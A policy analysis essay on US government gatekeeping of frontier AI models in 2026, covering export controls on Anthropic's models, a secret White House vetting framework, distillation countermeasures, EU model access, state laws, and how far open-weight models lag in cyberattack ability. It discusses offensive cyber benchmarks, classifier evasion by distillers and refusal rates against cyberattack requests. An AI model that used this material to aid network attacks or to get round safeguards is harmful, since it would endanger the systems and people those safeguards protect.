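The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" under its section on frontier models. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's note to clients, concludes that developers keep control over when they release a model. It also warns that voluntary terms may later appear in government contracts and guidance for regulated industries, where companies can't decline them as easily.

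Some of this built on existing practice. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) had reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models. The order added classified testing by national security agencies and gave the government a role in choosing early users.

The order also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. This is close to what IAPS wanted. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order relies on funds Congress had already approved, so it is unclear who will pay for the tools or for a new clearinghouse to coordinate fixes for software flaws.

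### How voluntary the system has been

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure it complied. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they now needed to check their users' nationality, which goes well beyond the identity checks most customers face.

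The government restored a small group of defenders' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described the talks as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

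On 26 June, OpenAI also held back a model, limiting GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group at the government's request instead of releasing it openly as planned. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the administration had to approve each customer. OpenAI's announcement said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean anything from informing the government as a courtesy to letting it reject partners. The company objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

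In July, two unnamed people told CNBC that the Trump administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models. A White House official replied that the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing. Its main argument is that a company will find it hard to refuse a government "request" after watching the government switch off a rival's best product. The think tank leans left and has long opposed Trump, but this argument doesn't depend on his motives. The article accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

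The administration can correctly reply that the export controls came from a separate power, so they don't literally violate the order's ban on licensing. But that does little to reassure developers, who have to consider everything the government can do, not only one order. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a permit scheme that Congress had not authorized. But courts can do so only if someone sues, and a company that wants its model back on sale next week has good reason to negotiate instead. A customer left off the list has even less legal recourse, because the order states that it creates no rights enforceable in court.

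### A framework outsiders can't read

The administration finished the detailed framework by its August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. The next day, staff from selected companies reviewed it at the White House. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three people who said there were no plans to publish it.

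Three people familiar with the White House's AI vetting policy told Politico that it doesn't apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). Open models were then less capable than the best closed ones, which may explain the exemption. But the exemption fits badly with the order, whose threshold is based on what a model can do, not how its developer distributes it. An open-weight model that crossed the threshold would present the same danger as a closed one, and nobody could withdraw it after release.

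The exemption didn't give open-weight developers a say in the rules. Smaller and open-source companies were largely absent from the August meetings, although Nvidia, which supports open models, took part. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes the complaint that big laboratories can plan around rules their smaller competitors have never seen. A start-up that doesn't know which abilities will trigger a review can't tell investors or customers when its model will go on sale.

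In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked Trump on 9 September to publish the White House AI framework. They praised the administration's aim of developing AI safely but wanted the public to know how the government reviews models. Companies were eager to become trusted partners, but nobody outside the administration knew how to qualify, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

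On 29 September the White House announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president used the occasion to promote working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The August framework remained secret, and in mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed which models it covers as an unanswered question. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are one critic's view.

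The public has lost another source of information about the models. Officials told the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, to stop publishing its reviews while agencies carried out the June order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites The Wall Street Journal.

### Is a government gatekeeper a good idea?

The best argument for the order is that someone outside the companies should measure their models' dangerous abilities. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the benchmark is a better basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order provided, and that a future mandatory system could use it. A developer has an interest in finding its own model safe enough to sell. The NSA doesn't share that interest, and it knows far more about what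 foreign hackers can already do.

The Congressional Research Service says the voluntary design may still let dangerous models through if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems gives spies another target. That is a real concern, since the Mythos Preview intruders got in through a trusted organisation.

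Favouritism is the most serious objection to letting officials choose the partners. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and withholding it from the Democrats, or delaying one company's release while allowing a release by a competitor in which the president's family has invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but if the list and the criteria are secret, the people who lost out might never find out. Tech Policy Press warns that the order lets the administration pick winners and losers. Companies can play favourites too, as the lobbying for Mythos Preview showed, but a customer rejected by one company can go to another, which wouldn't help if the government controlled every developer's list.

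Secrecy is easier to defend for the tests than for the partner list. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers would learn what the agency considers dangerous. Publishing the qualifications for a trusted partner, such as requiring a water company to have a security team and a clean record, would reveal very little that helps attackers.

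The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish the criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. The tests would stay classified, but government-funded research centres, including ones run by MITRE and MIT, would assess the models. Officials would still make the final decision. At present the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, so nobody with the right expertise can catch a mistake. The centres don't depend on AI companies for money, and they already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. However, their assessments would take time, and the government has only 30 days with each model.

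The Center for American Progress would rather have Congress write the rules. It accepts that a president may need the power to temporarily restrict a model, including an open-weight one, but wants public disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. It calls two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, early attempts at this. Clear legal limits would also help the government act quickly in a real emergency, since a developer could comply without worrying that it was giving up its right to object.

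### Measures against distillation

The White House has discussed distillation much more than it has regulated it. Neither its April memo nor the September advisory makes distillation an offence. In the memo, the White House promised to share information about foreign copying campaigns with American companies, and the advisory recommended defences.

Executive Order 14409 aims partly to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but none of its instructions to agencies mentions distillation. It tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under laws against identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud. Prosecutors might try the fraud laws on somebody who opened thousands of accounts under false names. But the order's priority is break-ins, and a customer who pays for answers and then trains a model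 on them hasn't broken into anything in the usual sense. The alleged organisers of such copying are also mostly in China, beyond the reach of American courts.

Sanctions avoid that problem because the government can impose them without arresting anyone. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which took effect in January 2023, provides for sanctions on foreigners involved in significant theft of American trade secrets. The law probably doesn't cover ordinary distillation, since it's hard to call an answer secret when the provider sells it to any paying customer. It would more plausibly cover the theft of encrypted reasoning traces.

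The Commerce Department can also restrict exports to a company by adding it to the Entity List. It added Z.AI in January 2025 for allegedly helping the Chinese military. If the NSA, CISA and FBI are right about Z.AI's later copying, the listing did not stop it from using American models. Resellers make such restrictions hard to enforce.

Antitrust law limits how American companies can cooperate. It is fairly safe for them to share technical signs of a copying campaign, such as the network addresses a reseller uses. Agreeing to refuse the same customer is riskier, because a court might treat it as a boycott by competitors. In 2015 Congress exempted the sharing of information about cyber threats from antitrust law, but a paying customer who breaks the terms of service isn't obviously a cyber threat. Companies could reduce the risk by sharing evidence and then deciding separately whether to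 refuse a customer.

Of the measures in force in December 2026, November's rule on overseas computing power probably hurts the accused developers most. It limits what they can do with the answers they have already collected, though it doesn't concern copying itself.

### Europe's right to examine models

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself. The Commission can require access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It can do this when a developer's documents aren't enough to determine whether the developer has obeyed the law, or to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU. The Commission's power to fine developers began in August 2026, and it can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover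 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act's strictest duties apply to models that pose what it calls systemic risk. Toh and Jain note that the EU presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold is easy to check, but it becomes less useful as developers find ways to build equally capable models with less computing.

A voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, covers outside researchers in more detail. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They also agree to give some evaluators free access, after release, to the model's most capable version, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, and not to retaliate against those who test responsibly. As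 written, these terms are much better than what most academics get today, but the developer still selects the evaluators, and the Code sets no minimum number.

Neither document requires a developer to offer tiers to its customers. They may not cover the models European officials most want to see, because the Act applies to models on the EU market. If an American company gives a model only to a few American partners, it can argue that the model never reached that market.

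European governments' access to AI models depends partly on decisions made in Washington. In June, Anthropic reportedly gave ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos Preview shortly before the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Mythos 5. When the framework was ready in August, it was unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. When Axios asked, the EU declined to comment and the UK didn't reply.

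Britain has had mixed results since then. Anthropic left the UK's AI Security Institute out of its tests of Mythos 5.1 in September. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't easily tell whether the US government played a part. But OpenAI let the same institute test its two Astra models without their cybersecurity safeguards. Foreign testers can evidently still get deep access to some of the strongest American models, but they can't rely on it, which makes it hard for a government to plan its defences around those models.

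The United States has reasonable grounds for caution about sharing models with weak safeguards. Each government that receives one is another place it could leak from, and an ally's spies may want to use the model as well as test it. But a German hospital and an American one may run the same program, with the same flaws, and attackers who can't get into one may try the other.

### What the American states require

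The law firm Pillsbury noted in June that New York and California had passed laws on frontier models while Congress was still discussing a draft that would temporarily override some state AI laws. Illinois joined them in July. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe the main duties for large developers:

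| State | When the law applies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

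None of the three requires a developer to sort its customers into tiers, verify their identities or give researchers special access. A company could sell its strongest model to any paying customer and still comply, as long as it published its framework and met the law's other requirements.

The laws may still make voluntary tiers harder to abandon. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company whose framework limits a dangerous ability to vetted customers must keep to that limit or publicly change the framework. This gives Kembery and Reed's proposal legal force it lacked in 2024, but it also gives cautious companies a reason to promise as little as possible. The Illinois audits could eventually help with the proposal's other weakness, since an outside auditor could check whether a company had followed its own access rules.

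## Do open-weight models make access tiers pointless?

Access rules restrict only people who need the provider's model. If another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model a few months later, attackers can download it, train away its refusals and use it without a provider monitoring them. The restriction would then have delayed misuse a little, while honest users had to pass checks or go without the model.

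In 2026 attackers waited about six or seven months for a downloadable model comparable to Mythos Preview. Large software companies used that time to fix many flaws. Volunteer-run open-source projects fixed far fewer, so the delay mainly helped organizations that had the staff to use it.

### How far behind are the open models?

Researchers usually express the gap as a lag. If an open-weight model comes out on date D, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as well, then

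lag = D − T

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this formula to an overall index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In June, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched a score that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI uses its own index, which combines many benchmarks, and found an average lag of four months since January.

The lag in hacking ability has usually been longer. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 with older closed models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against company networks. It put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a similar lag using a cyber version of Epoch AI's index. The newest measurement, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably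 to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), appeared on 8 December.

| Source | What it measured | Date | Best open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall ability | May | Average of several | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb | Overall ability | June | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | July | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | July | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
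| Barry | Combined hacking benchmarks | October | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Harder simulated network attacks | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4.5 months |

None of these measurements covers biology. AISI warns that its cyber results don't measure other abilities, so a provider can't use them to decide when to relax its biology safeguards.

### Why benchmarks can misstate the danger

An open model can score as well as the best closed models on a general index and still be much worse at attacking computer networks. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's overall index in October. But Kimi failed all 12 attempts at Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, while Astra succeeded in every run it completed.

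Its predecessor, Kimi K3, showed the same pattern. In a joint British and American test in July, it scored 32.2% overall for cyberattack ability, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent work, which would have taught it little about hacking. This explanation is a guess, but it fits with how Fable's classifiers pushed Z.AI's researchers to use other models.

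Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from how the testers ran the open models. They often used outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and faults at those companies can lower a model's score.

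Other errors make open models look weaker than they are. AISI did not try to get the best performance out of them, whereas an attacker who holds the weights can spend months adapting a model to one kind of target. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* finds that the closed models' remaining advantage is mostly in reliability over long operations, not basic knowledge of security. A patient attacker with some skill can make up for part of that difference by stepping in when the model gets stuck.

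The December result has its own limits. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kimi completed one of the simulated attacks in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the two models could differ substantially. The networks also had no defenders watching them, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

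Moonshot says it deliberately weakened the model before publishing it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed hacking data, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how Moonshot measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. AISI did not test exploit writing separately, so its results don't settle whether the effort worked, but in its tests the released model could still attack a network about as well as Mythos 5 and refused none of the tasks.

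### What a delay can buy

AISI calls the lag "preparation time". Defenders who have the restricted model can look for flaws and fix them before attackers get anything comparable. Companies can also improve their monitoring, and governments can decide whom to call when a hospital's systems go down.

A case with invented numbers shows how much this depends on the defenders. They know of 1,000 serious flaws when a developer gives them a new model, and each month they fix a tenth of those that remain. After t months the number left is

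flaws left = 1,000 × 0.9ᵗ

An open equivalent would normally arrive after eight months. Distillation cuts that to five.

| Open equivalent arrives | Flaws left if defenders fix a tenth each month | Flaws left if nobody patches |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After 5 months | 590 | 1,000 |
| After 8 months | 430 | 1,000 |

Distillation leaves attackers with 160 more flaws to use, an increase of 37%. To get down to 430 flaws in only five months, defenders would have to fix about 15.5% a month instead of 10%. Faster patching and measures against copying can therefore partly substitute for each other.

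If nobody patches the 1,000 flaws, all of them will still be there for attackers to find whenever the open-weight model is released. The delay has some value because it postpones attacks, but it leaves nobody safer afterwards, so in that case the objection to tiers is largely right.

The example makes the defenders' position look better than it is. It covers only flaws they know about, but attackers with a strong model will find others. It also counts a flaw as fixed once somebody has written a patch, even though many users won't install it for weeks.

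### How long Mythos-level hacking stayed restricted

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. That month, AISI reported that the model was the first to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. By May, a newer version completed this simulation in six of ten attempts and AISI's other simulation in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

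Anthropic was not the only company with such ability for long. AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April and lists both it and Mythos Preview as having made some of the largest jumps it had seen. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 for general sale with safeguards, and Anthropic did much the same with Fable 5 in June. Honest customers could therefore buy a good part of the ability within about two months, although the classifiers blocked much of the security work.

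Attackers who wanted the ability without a provider's safeguards had to wait longer. In July, NIST, the US standards agency, reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, while the most capable US models completed 28.5. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI compared K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, which succeeded Mythos Preview in June and is presumably at least as capable. If Anthropic was right in September that GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking, the wait was slightly shorter.

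Closed models had improved further by then. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models completed Zero Energy. Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro had both failed at it. Open models have caught up with the restricted models of last spring and summer, but not with those of this autumn.

### What defenders fixed in that time

The best public record covers open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. By 22 May, the company had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97 (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629 (Anthropic, 2026).

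Maintainers therefore fixed about 100 flaws a month between those dates, or roughly 3.3% of the reports open at the time. At that rate, the 1,000 flaws in the invented example would fall only to about 765 in eight months, or 845 in five. Distillation would result in 80 fewer fixes, rather than 160 fewer, because defenders would be repairing flaws more slowly to begin with.

The comparison is rough because the reports cover flaws of every severity, many were recent, and some are probably false alarms, since 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check. Maintainers initially patched serious flaws at a somewhat higher rate, fixing 75 of the 530 that Anthropic had reported (14%) by 22 May, within weeks of the launch. But the number of unpatched reports tripled by November. This growth doesn't mean that the software became less safe, because the flaws existed before they were reported.

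VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports only 217 fixes, just 15 of them since September. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the difference to how fixes are counted. The 217 are entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every patch that maintainers have released, whether or not they answered the report. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its article with an advertisement, but some of its other criticisms are harder to dismiss. For example, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

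VulnCheck also counted 442 catalogued flaws that Anthropic was credited with discovering, and found that attackers had exploited only two. It takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. An equally good explanation is that owners used the delay as intended, to fix the flaws before attackers could exploit them.

Maintainers lack time more than information. Several told Anthropic in May that they were badly overstretched, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Górny, who packages software for Gentoo Linux, explains in *The next circle of security hell* (2026) that even valid reports require someone to judge how serious the flaw is and whether a proposed fix breaks anything else. A longer restriction would help maintainers only if it came with money or staff.

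Companies that could pay people to fix their own code did much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks included more than five times the usual number of patches. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, publicly disclosed more than 3.5 times as many serious flaws in June as in any month before the Mythos announcement. Greater interest in looking for bugs may explain part of the rise.

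Some of this work didn't need a restricted model. Anthropic says business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The benefit of Mythos is therefore the difference between what defenders did with it and what they would have done with the best public models. Nobody has measured that difference across the industry, but Mozilla's results suggest it was large for at least one company.

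Publishing a fix can also help attackers work out the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October study in which GLM-5.3 turned fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) covers an article arguing that developers must now release patches faster, because keeping quiet about a flaw protects users less than it did.

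Widely used software, including GitLab, also had a run of critical flaws in October, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) saw this as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. The emergency came before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so the release of those weights can't have caused it. But it suggests that seven months were not enough to finish the repairs.

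### What restriction costs everyone else

A company that limits a powerful model to a short list of users decides whose software becomes safer first and how long everyone else waits, and it may have commercial reasons for the wait. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the programmer's blog *I've done some things*, suggests that Anthropic held Mythos back largely because it was expensive to run and the company was short of capacity. Anthropic's own explanation is that it needed time to build safeguards. Its later release of Fable 5 fits both explanations, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason mattered more.

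Restricting access to a model also makes a company's other claims about it hard to check. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic asks the public to trust it without releasing details. *Will It Mythos?* tried to test the claim by checking whether other models could find nine flaws that Mythos had found. Several models recognised each flaw when pointed to it, but that is much easier than finding it in a large program. If Mythos had been an open-weight model, sceptics could have run both it and the other models themselves.

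Small firms and poorer countries lose most when access is by invitation. Glasswing left out most of the world even after its June expansion. Shared software reduces the loss because one fix protects everyone who installs it. For example, one of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard was in DHIS2, a system that health ministries in many poorer countries use to manage medical data. But a fix to DHIS2 doesn't help with a program that a local contractor wrote for one ministry.

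Open models can fill some of that gap because they are cheap and users can run them without sending confidential code to a foreign company. In AISI's July tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Low prices also help attackers. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro in December cost around $42.

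The objection's two complaints are also strongest at different times. Once an open model matches the restricted one, attackers and most honest defenders can both get the ability elsewhere. The restriction burdens honest users mainly before then, while they have no substitute.

### When to relax a tier

A provider should relax a restriction when another month of it would prevent less harm than it causes. In the invented example, defenders fix 100 flaws in the first month and 43 in the ninth, while people without access lose about the same amount in both months. The case for keeping a tier closed therefore weakens over time, even if no rival appears. It weakens faster if the defenders with access have stopped making progress, since the provider could then admit others who would use the model.

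Developers have the clearest reason to relax restrictions on a model when an open-weight model matches it at the dangerous task itself. By that standard, Anthropic now has little reason to keep Mythos 5's skill at attacking networks from a small firm with a legitimate use for it. OpenAI has more reason to restrict Astra, because Kimi K3.1 Pro could not do what Astra did on Zero Energy. AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027, so that reason will probably disappear within about a year.

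Better safeguards can justify wider access sooner. OpenAI tested its models on its own collection of attempts to trick them into helping with cyberattacks. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That makes it safer to sell Astra with its safeguards on, but doesn't show that strangers should get a version without them.

A provider can relax its entry rules and still monitor use. Attackers kept using Claude through August 2026 even though they could have downloaded capable open models, perhaps because a hosted model is more convenient and often better. As long as some attackers keep using hosted models, the provider can still catch them and warn their victims.

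Biology calls for more caution. The human immune system can't be patched like software, and new vaccines or better screening of DNA orders can take years, so a few months' delay allows less preparation. But a single successful attack could do far more damage than one more computer break-in. Unless a provider has good evidence that an equivalent open model exists, it should keep its biology safeguards in place for the public and let vetted biologists bypass them.
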